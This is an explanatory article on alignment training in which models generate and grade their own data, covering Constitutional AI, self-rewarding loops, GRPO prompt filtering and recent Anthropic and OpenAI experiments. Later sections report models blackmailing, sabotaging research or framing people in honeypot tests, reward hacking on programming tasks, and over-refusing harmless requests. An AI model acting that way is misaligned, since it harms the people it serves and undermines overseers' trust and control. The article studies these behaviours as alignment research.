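# Who controls alignment when humans curate only the prompts

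## How models came to write and grade their own training answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this stage, it has learned a great deal and can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of responding to requests for help. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and decline some requests. This second stage, called alignment training, uses prompts, answers to those prompts, and judgements of which answers are good.

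A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the definitions of any software tools the model may use. In early alignment training, people supplied good answers and compared others whose quality was uncertain. In many current pipelines, models both write and grade the answers. These self-generated alignment pipelines leave people with fewer decisions, and one of the largest is which prompts to use.

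### Imitation, grading and AI feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, so whoever writes those answers decides what the model learns. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, then adjust the model to make each successive word of the answer more probable given the prompt.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own answers instead of copying supplied ones. It samples answers, something grades them, and training pushes the model towards those with higher grades. People can't grade hundreds of thousands of answers fast enough to keep up with a training run, so developers train a second model to do it. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train this second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict the choice. It gives every answer a score r, and in the standard set-up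 the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training against these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that in RLHF a preference model already grades the answers during training, and people influence those grades only through the tens of thousands of comparisons they made beforehand. With AI feedback, a judge model makes those comparisons instead of people. A judge model is any model that grades or ranks answers during training. It usually works from a specification, a written statement of how the trained model should behave.

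Price explains much of the change. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. At those rates, the 182,831 harmfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues used would cost more than $180,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. Speed also matters, because a developer who changes the objective can edit the specification and rerun the AI judge instead of collecting human labels again.

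*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a 2024 survey of the field by Cao, Lu and colleagues, also argues that as models approach or pass human skill, people find it harder to write answers worth imitating and to tell which of two answers is better. Before relying on models to judge answers, Bai and colleagues tested how well they could do it. They assembled 438 pairs of answers, 217 of them new and deliberately hard, and asked models to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless answer in each pair. Larger models did better, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped them further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers had ranked the answers themselves, so the test measured agreement with a small group at Anthropic, the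 company that makes Claude.

Human labels also had faults. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to awkward questions, and the assistant trained on their labels often flatly refused to discuss the subject. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. Random errors by crowdworkers partly cancel out across a large dataset, but a judge model repeats its bias on every prompt.

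### One harmful request, followed through

Constitutional AI started the wider use of AI feedback. Its inventors illustrated its steps with a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

The request goes first to an assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone, which recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then append a fixed instruction asking the same model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last reply. The model responds that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers next ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the plan and mentions the legal risk.

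This cycle runs four times for each prompt. Each time, the software randomly picks one of 16 pairs of critique and revision instructions. Bai and colleagues call these pairs principles, and together they make up the constitution. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made the results almost no worse for large models. Most of the reduction in harm at this stage therefore came from the instruction to revise, combined with what the model had already learned "harmful" to mean.

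The researchers then drop the critiques and attach each revised reply to the original request, as if the assistant had given it straight away. They use SFT to train a pretrained model on these pairs. To keep the model useful, they also train it on ordinary answers from the helpful assistant, two for each of 135,296 everyday prompts.

For the RL stage, the newly trained model writes two fresh answers to the wifi request. The judge model, which in the basic version is a plain pretrained model, is given the request, the two answers labelled A and B, and one principle from another set of 16. One such principle is to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The software stores the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the label, so the label reflects the judge's uncertainty. This worked much better than recording only which answer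 won. In a variant, the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing. It then tends to put nearly all the probability on one answer, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the trained assistant otherwise drifted towards extreme answers.

A preference model learns from these AI labels on harmfulness and from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF, in which the assistant answers prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

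Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants preferred the new one to a rival whose harmfulness labels came from people, and found it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. For these tests, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to favour a reasoned refusal over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The rival had learned from labels collected before that instruction, when evasive answers were rewarded. Bai and colleagues say the change probably lowered the rival's scores, which would explain part of the gap.

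### Who wrote the prompts in 2022

Crowdworkers wrote the first batch of harmful requests while trying to bait earlier models into bad behaviour, which developers call red teaming. A pretrained model, shown a few examples at a time, wrote many more. The RL stage then added several hundred thousand model-written prompts of both kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Written by people | Written by models, for SFT and RL | Written by models, for RL only | Human share |
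|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team | 42,496 | 140,335 | 491,142 | 6.3% |
| Helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 | 474,300 | 22.2% |
| All | 177,792 | 140,335 | 965,442 | 13.9% |

In the founding example of the method, people already wrote only a minority of the prompts overall. They wrote a little over half of those for the SFT stage, but about one in seven of the almost 1.3 million in the whole RL set. They wrote about one in sixteen of that set's red-team prompts, which were used for the training on harm.

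People did more in this pipeline than curate prompts. They made every helpfulness comparison, and the researchers wrote the worked examples that showed the models how to critique, revise and choose. The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, but that description fits little beyond the harmfulness labels. People also did not write most of the prompts, which is another reason the phrase "humans curate only the prompts" would have been wrong.

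### The decisions that stay with people

Taking the human labels out of a pipeline leaves a number of choices that someone has to make before or during the run. In Constitutional AI they looked like this:

- The specification. The researchers wrote both sets of principles, by their own account in an ad hoc way. They also rewrote some of them to steer the judge away from accusatory or overblown answers.
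- The prompts. Someone decides which ones training uses and how often each kind appears, which together make up the prompt distribution. Writing prompts is only one part of this; a person can also select, weight or discard what a model has written.
- The judge model. The basic version used a pretrained model, and the variant with reasoning used the helpful assistant.
- The starting model, meaning the model as it is before the training in question, with whatever habits it already has. Here it was a pretrained model, but its first lessons came from an assistant that had learned helpfulness from people.
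- The filters, the rules for which answers and grades reach training and in what form. Bai and colleagues kept the revisions from all four rounds and capped the confidence of the reasoning judge.
- The stopping point. Too much RL made the assistant harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or led it to pad most of its replies to red-team prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

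Later pipelines removed some items from this list, though none of the well-known ones removed them all. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-Align, a method in which people wrote principles, a few worked examples, and a small set of seed prompts from which a model generated the rest. The starting model had no earlier alignment training, not even to be helpful. Without human comparisons, the result depended more on the specification and the starting model.

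In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and judge them. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them, and trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It does this through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs without a separate preference model. The updated model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a language model to pick the winner, so the scores reflect another model's preferences.

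The specification is now a grading prompt of a few lines, which *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reprints. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way, and so on up to five. None of those three points concerns harm, so the model relies on its earlier training there. Choosing the starting model also means choosing the judge, which is awkward because language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, a bias Lambert notes in reviewing the research on judges.

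*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that if the judge doesn't improve along with the answering model, its feedback stops being informative and the model learns to score higher without giving better answers. The survey describes a proposed remedy, meta-rewarding, that hands even more of the training to the model. It gives the model a third job, grading its own grading, so that the judge trains as well. Self-rewarding methods also did poorly at mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve this by having the model judge solutions step by step.

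A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), reduces the loop to something close to the limiting case. It drops the written grading prompt and sets the reward for an answer equal to the logarithm of the probability that the current model already gives it. If the training fits perfectly, each round raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1 + 1/β, where β is the usual DPO setting that governs how far one round may move the model. Suppose β is 1 and the model starts out twice as likely to help with the wifi request as to decline it. After one round it is four times as likely to help, and after two rounds sixteen times. Had it started out twice as likely to decline, two rounds of the same training on the same prompt would have made it sixteen times as likely to decline. Whoever put the wifi request into the prompt set decided that the model would strengthen its existing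 habit on that question, but the starting model determined whether that habit was to help or to decline.

People do more than this in real pipelines, and they often put the most effort into the specification. In 2024 Anthropic described how it trained Claude's character (quoted in Willison, 2024). Claude generated all the data and ranked its own replies by how well they fitted a list of traits. Researchers built and adjusted that list by hand, closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

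However, a model can also write part of the specification. Many developers now use rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model uses to grade answers to one particular prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has ten items, ranging from a hard rule that there be exactly five artefacts to a softer principle about engaging language. A model usually writes the rubric for each prompt, following instructions written by people, and perhaps nobody has read the individual rubrics.

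Human comparisons also remain in use. Lambert reports that models now write most SFT answers, but that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that evaluation still depends on people to create benchmarks and decide the right answers.

### A production pipeline in 2026

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how a specification enters training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its current specification, replaced a list of standalone principles with a document of more than 80 pages that explains the company's reasons at length and states that it has final authority over all other guidance and training. It can serve as instructions to the model. Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of its two lead authors, speaking for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, considered its use in creating and grading training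 data more important.

Claude does much of that creating and grading. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post announcing the document, Claude uses the constitution to produce material that teaches its content, conversations in which it might matter, replies in line with its values, and rankings of possible replies. These include prompts, answers and grades, and Anthropic can use them all to train later versions of Claude.

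*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of training. The model first trains on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems that behave well. It then goes through SFT on high-quality chat answers, followed by RL across varied environments, each of which combines prompts with a way of scoring the model's behavior. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

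One dataset in their experiments, called "difficult advice", shows how little of the text in such a set humans need to write. The constitution is split into sections, which are used to generate scenarios where a user needs help with a hard, consequential problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Claude drafts the prompt, then reviews it with some guidance on quality. A first answer is generated under a temporary system prompt that encourages replies in the spirit of the constitution. Finally, Claude rereads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it.

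People designed that sequence and wrote the guidance. They also chose Sonnet 4 to do the writing over the more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to harmful acts such as blackmail in fictional tests. The prompts here were derived from the specification, so whoever edits the constitution also indirectly changes what the prompts will be about. The constitution's acknowledgements credit several Claude models with giving feedback on drafts and, in many cases, writing first-draft text for the human authors.

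Anthropic's staff still settle the final wording, pick the models, set the filters and decide when a run is finished. A pipeline in which humans curate only the prompts is therefore a limiting case, but it is only a few steps away. A model would draft the specification, and nobody would revise it. The model from the last round would serve as the next starting model and as its own judge, while software would filter the answers and end the run. What would people control if they chose only the prompts?

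## What the choice of prompts can and cannot determine

People who chose only the prompts would decide which situations the model trains on. What it learned to do in those situations would depend on the grades and the starting model. A short formula shows how the prompts, grades and starting model combine, and when the mix of prompts affects the result.

### What RL training maximises

In its standard form, RL for language models looks for the model π with the highest value of

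J(π) = average over prompts x of [ average over answers y of r(x, y) − β · D(x) ]

- x is a prompt drawn from the prompt distribution. A kind of prompt that makes up 10% of the set carries 10% of the weight in the outer average.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. The inner average runs over the model's own answers.
- r(x, y) is the reward, meaning the grade from the judge model or preference model.
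- D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the model's answers to x, and it is zero if those answers are as likely as they were before training.
- β is the price of moving away from the starting model. A high β keeps the model close to its old habits, and a low one lets the grades dominate.

The prompt distribution enters only through the outer average. The specification and the judge act through r, and the starting model acts through π₀.

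### The best answers to one prompt

Take a single prompt, and suppose the model could learn any mix of answers to it. At the best mix, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer raises the total. That is true only if r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. The form is much older than language models: physicists call it a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. One can also read it as a Bayesian update, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) does, with the starting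 model as the prior and the grades in the role of evidence.

Suppose refusing a harmful request earns 1, helping earns 0, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, so a starting model that refuses half the time ends up refusing 88% of the time. Always refusing would earn 1, but the penalty of 0.35 would reduce that to 0.65. Refusing 88% of the time earns 0.88, which the penalty of 0.16 reduces to 0.72.

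Now suppose the starting model refuses only 1% of the time. With the same prompt, judge and β, training raises that rate to just 7%. To reach 88%, the developer would have to cut β to about 0.15, which isn't a decision about prompts. An answer that the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training, however well the judge would have graded it.

The formula for the optimal policy π* does not include a prompt's share of the training set. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) includes a proof that shows why. The objective J is an average of separate problems, one for each prompt, and a model that can answer every prompt independently can solve them all at once. Raising a prompt's share from 1% to 10% gives it ten times the weight in J but doesn't change its best answers. With a fixed reward and a fully flexible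 model, the only decision about a prompt that would affect the optimum is whether to include it.

### Why the mix matters in practice

Real models aren't fully flexible. They use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. The effect of the prompt mix then depends on whether the model can distinguish between the prompts.

In this example, β stays at 0.5 and the starting refusal rate stays at 50%. The model is trained on a mixture of harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The reward is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. If the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, it must have the same refusal rate for both. When a share s of the requests is harmful, the average reward is s for refusing and 1 − s for answering, so the odds of refusing become e^((2s − 1)/β).

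| Harmful share of the prompts | Cannot tell them apart: refuses | Can tell them apart: refuses harmful | Can tell them apart: refuses harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of everything | 88% | 12% |
| 70% | 69% of everything | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 83% of everything | 88% | 12% |

A lower β makes the confused model more extreme. At β = 0.1, a set with 70% harmful prompts would lead it to refuse 98% of all prompts.

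Most models separate many requests easily and confuse some. Their behavior then depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts within each group that the model treats alike. A set can be half harmful overall while 90% of its questions about poisons are harmful. A model that can't distinguish a poisoner from a worried parent would then refuse 83% of questions from either. Adding harmless questions about poisons would help the parent, but adding harmless questions about cooking would not.

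Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that training spreads furthest to prompts the model already represents in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the starting model's internal activations. After training, they gave the models these prompts and had GPT-5.4 score how evil each reply was. Replies to more distant prompts were less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation uses scores averaged over bins of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts are probably less predictable. Format mattered as well as subject, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice,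 while keeping the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

The objective contains no term for a prompt that never appears in training, so it doesn't reward good behaviour there, and the penalty β · D(x) doesn't protect the old behaviour. The model's answers to such a prompt depend on the starting model and on side effects of training elsewhere. In RL these side effects tend to be modest because, as Lambert explains, the model trains on its own answers, so updates stay close to answers that were already likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many ways to solve a new task, RL favours those closest to the starting model, while SFT can end up far away. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment drifted steadily during SFT on narrow tasks but stayed much closer to its original level during RL.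 Adding a KL penalty to SFT generally reduced the drift, and a larger β reduced it more. A curator who leaves a topic out of RL therefore mostly leaves the starting model's habits on that topic in place, whether good or bad.

Training also stops long before the model's answers to every prompt have reached their optimum. Each update averages the contributions of the prompts in a batch, so a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the set accounts for roughly 1% of the update. Answers to common types therefore get closer to the optimum than answers to rare types, which may barely change.

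The assumption of a fixed reward also fails when the grades come from a preference model, because that model was itself trained on a set of prompts. Suppose 70% of its training comparisons concern harmful requests, where the label favours refusing, and 30% concern harmless ones, where it favours answering. If the preference model can't tell the two apart, it fits the data best by scoring refusals about 0.85 points higher than answers on every prompt. An assistant trained against those scores with β = 0.5 would refuse 84% of both harmful and harmless requests, even if it could distinguish them perfectly. Changing the prompts in the later RL stage wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is in the grades. A curator therefore needs to check the distribution of prompts used to train the preference model as well as the one used to train the assistant.

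### Prompts that drop out of training

The model can learn only from answers it samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight or sixteen. It takes each answer's grade, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. If every answer gets the same grade, all the results are zero, and the grades on that prompt don't change the model.

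Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how often a prompt produces no update when answers are marked either right or wrong. If k of the G answers in a group are right, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. If the model gets a prompt right with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

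For the harmful request, with groups of eight, the formula shows how the training signal shrinks as the model learns to refuse. The share of unanimous groups rises from under 1% when the model refuses half the time to 36% when it refuses 88% of the time. If the model starts out refusing only 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain no refusal, so the prompt rarely provides the contrast it was chosen for.

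Bay and Yearick applied this to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no signal, and even with groups of 64, 17% would give none. In a small simulated training run, the share of prompts giving no signal rose as the model mastered more of them.

Many developers now filter out prompts that give no training signal because the model's answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until each batch contains only prompts with both right and wrong answers. Adding this step to the rest of the recipe raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The recipe also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The starting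 model still matters because it determines which answers appear in the first groups sampled.

Other filters use different rules to select prompts. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half the sampled answers are wrong, and permanently removes those the model gets right more than 80% of the time. A prompt that is too hard at one step can return later. A method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* drops prompts once every answer is right but keeps those where every answer is wrong, since the improved model may solve some of them on a later pass.

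The effective prompt set, meaning the prompts that change the model, therefore differs from the curated one and shifts during the run. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. When groups are large, a small gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model gets right 5% or 95% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. A curator can't see any of this from a list of the training prompts, and would need to log, for each kind of prompt and at several points in the run, how many groups contained answers with different grades.

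The problem is most serious for safety, because the requests that a model handles worst can be the ones that drop out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, with each answer graded safe or unsafe. All the answers were unsafe in half the groups of eight. GRPO treats such a group the same as one in which all the answers are safe, since every answer in both gets zero advantage. Only the KL penalty and a term that encourages variety still affected training in these groups, and on difficult prompts the models kept giving unsafe answers, which became more varied.

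More harmful prompts of the same sort wouldn't have fixed this. Chen and colleagues instead gave the model a safe reference answer to imitate for each harmful prompt. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of safe answers sampled during training from 24% to 50%. They also applied an extra KL penalty to harmless prompts only, to preserve the model's earlier helpfulness without limiting changes on harmful ones. The list of prompts doesn't determine who supplies the reference answers or where the penalty applies, and both remedies depend on those choices.

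Judge models often give scores on a fine scale, so exact ties are rare, but when scores are nearly tied, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into full-sized updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that with noisy scores of this kind, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers. The judge itself can introduce noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a judge may score the same content differently when only its presentation changes, and that these errors can outweigh the real differences within a group. When the model gives eight equally good answers to a prompt, it may therefore learn from the judge's inconsistencies.

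### Where the judge's values come from

The formula for the best answers takes the grades as given. When the same model writes and grades the answers, it is unclear why a model that can tell which answer is less harmful doesn't give that answer in the first place, or how its grades can help if it can't tell.

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that pretraining stores human values inside the model, but that the model's ordinary answers make little use of them. (RLAIF is RL from AI feedback.) Pretraining rewards predicting all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with ethics. A specification that asks directly for the less harmful answer draws out what the model has stored, and training on the resulting grades brings its behaviour into line. The theory rests on three assumptions about h, the list of numbers with which the model internally represents a prompt together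 with an answer:

- An answer's true safety is h · v* plus random noise. The vector v* is a fixed direction among the model's representations, and the product measures how far h points along it. The noise stands for everything about safety that the model doesn't represent.
- The starting model's log-probability for an answer is h · w plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The direction w captures the model's existing habits.
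- Under a given specification, the judge prefers answers with a higher h · v_c, where v_c is the direction that the specification's wording activates.

Using h · v_c as the reward in the formula for π* changes the model's direction from w to w + v_c/β. For small changes, the model becomes safer if answers that score higher along v_c also tend to be safer. Young gives a two-dimensional example in which the fit between a direction and true safety runs from −1 to 1. With β = 1, training on a specification with a fit of 0.95 raises the model's fit from 0.1 to 0.63, while a specification with a fit of −0.8 would lower it to −0.40. Young warns that even a specification that doesn't look malicious, such as one asking for "authenticity" or for answers that aren't preachy, might lower the fit in this way.

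The starting model also limits how good the result can be. Let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the best estimate of it from h · v*. When choosing the safer of two answers, even an ideal specification achieves only a fraction ρ of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring. At ρ = 0.8, a fifth of the possible improvement cannot be achieved. Young cites earlier experiments in which a smaller judge reduced alignment quality by 4%, and an even smaller one reduced it by another 11%, as the theory would predict if larger models represent values better.

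Other evidence fits the idea that a model's weaknesses carry over into its judgements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model compared answers written with and without user feedback. It correctly preferred those written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could fix the problem by itself, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed the feedback. The lower figure is still well above chance, so the model could often recognise a better answer that it couldn't produce without feedback.

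If Young is right, extra prompts can't raise the ceiling, and a better judge may help more than a larger set of comparisons. Prompts are useful when they draw out answers that differ along v_c, since otherwise the judge has nothing to choose between. They are least useful for values that pretraining text barely covers, such as the norms of particular cultures, new ethical dilemmas, or standards that changed after the text was collected. More prompts on those subjects would only add unreliable grades, and Young concludes that human feedback remains necessary there.

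No new experiments test the theory, and it doesn't explain how the wording of a specification selects a direction. Even if a model represents values perfectly, there might be no wording that brings out the right one. The theory also fails for qualities that are best in moderation, such as assertiveness or formality, because moving further in one direction improves some answers and worsens others.

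The most important assumption for a curator is that v* and v_c are the same for every prompt. If they are, lessons from one set of prompts would carry over to all the others, and coverage would matter little. Li and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They extracted the internal direction associated with misaligned answers from models trained on different datasets. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse. Harmful fine-tuning produced these directions, so they don't refute a theory about values learned in pretraining. Still, if corrections behave similarly, one learned from advice-style prompts might carry over poorly to coding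 tasks, and a curator would have to cover those separately.

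## Experiments that change the prompts, the answers and the rewards one at a time

Li and colleagues' measurements did not show whether a correction learned on advice-style prompts would carry over to coding tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports a case in which it did. A model rewarded for good behaviour in conversations about health then cheated less on programming tasks. The researchers also trained two models on the same conversations with different rewards, which can partly separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the rewards.

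### Rewarding good character in 5% of the training

OpenAI's researchers started from a list of 15 traits and a list of 12 domains, which allow 180 combinations. The traits include truthfulness, fairness, attention to what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. The domains include health, law, games, mathematics and international relations. A language model receives the description of one trait and one domain, and writes a conversation that tests the trait in that domain. The researchers steer the model towards realistic situations with competing values, conflicting interests, hostile framing or uncertain facts, where neither a generic helpful reply nor a flat refusal would be good enough.

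Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. In one example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, the user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a 2020 trial that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria require the assistant to retract the claim clearly, invent no sources, keep the evidence on Crohn's separate from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check. In another, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan that works, with clear conditions for stopping and undoing the update.

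The researchers trained a model with RL on data that was 95% ordinary training data and 5% these conversations. They compared it with a baseline that had the same starting point and used the same amount of compute but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the new model 0.607. The new model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, on subjects such as deception, health advice and reward hacking (earning a high grade without doing the intended task). The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

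Sixteen of these evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products, so they look less like tests. The model improved on 14 of the 16, but by an average of only 3.6 points. That average is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

The subject of the conversations mattered little. When the researchers left out health and science conversations, the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. When they used only health conversations, it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, significantly on 14, and became significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on programming tasks with no honest solution rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behaviour learned in one field can therefore spread to others much further than Li and colleagues' finding of unrelated misalignment directions would suggest.

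The reward mattered a great deal. Another model trained on the same 5% of conversations, but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait-based reward improved significantly on seven. As the formula for the best answers predicts, practice on difficult situations had no measurable benefit without a reward for handling them well.

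OpenAI did not run the opposite comparison, in which the trait-based reward is applied to ordinary prompts. The health-only model comes closest, because the researchers describe its conversations as similar to their usual health training data. If ordinary prompts work just as well, most of the effect comes from the criteria and very little from the specially written situations. But the two are hard to separate completely, because a criterion about retracting a false citation, for example, is useful only in a conversation that contains one.

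The new model also refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that caution doesn't explain the gains, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all 20, when they counted only questions that both models answered. However, seven of those 20 evaluations test traits the model was trained on. The average gain across the other 13 was 0.061, and the gain was close to zero on the tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning, so more frequent refusals may account for most of the improvement on those two.

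Its abilities also improved, including a rise from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. OpenAI presents this as evidence that better behaviour didn't reduce capability. But the model's greater general ability could also explain some of the gains in behaviour, especially on tests that depend on getting facts right. The error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs, so they may understate how much the results would change if OpenAI trained the models again.

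### Good answers with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic kept the prompts fixed and changed the answers. They mostly used SFT, where the answers provide the training signal, as grades do in RL. The same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards.

The researchers wanted to improve Claude's behaviour in honeypots, test scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In the three honeypots they used, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically in 22% of runs on average.

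Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots that resembled the tests. They sampled answers, had a judge model discard those in which the assistant took the bait, and trained on about 10,000 of the rest. The rate at which the model took the bait in the tests fell only to 15%. Choosing answers with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think that this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

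Next, the researchers sampled answers under a temporary system prompt, which they removed before training. The best version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%. The assistant refused to misbehave in both datasets, but explained its reasons more fully in this one. In a published example from the plain dataset, the assistant rejects sabotaging a rival system in one sentence. In an example from the better dataset, it works through its obligations, objects to an unfair performance measure and looks for a proper way to complain. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset, so dataset size doesn't explain the gap.

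Anthropic's "difficult advice" dataset changes the prompts as well. The user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma, so the prompts are quite unlike the tests. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of honeypots.

| Training prompts | How the researchers produced the answers | Unethical actions in the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
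| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots | Filtered | 15% |
| Honeypots | Temporary system prompt, then filtered | about 3% |
| Honeypots, larger set | Temporary system prompt, then filtered | about 1% |
| Users' dilemmas | Temporary system prompt, then rewritten | about 1% |
| Users' dilemmas, without the prompt rewrite | Temporary system prompt, then rewritten | 2% |
| Users' dilemmas | Temporary system prompt, not rewritten | 19% |

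The last two rows each show the result of leaving out one step of the six-step pipeline. When Claude did not review and rewrite the prompt, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate. When it did not rewrite the answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

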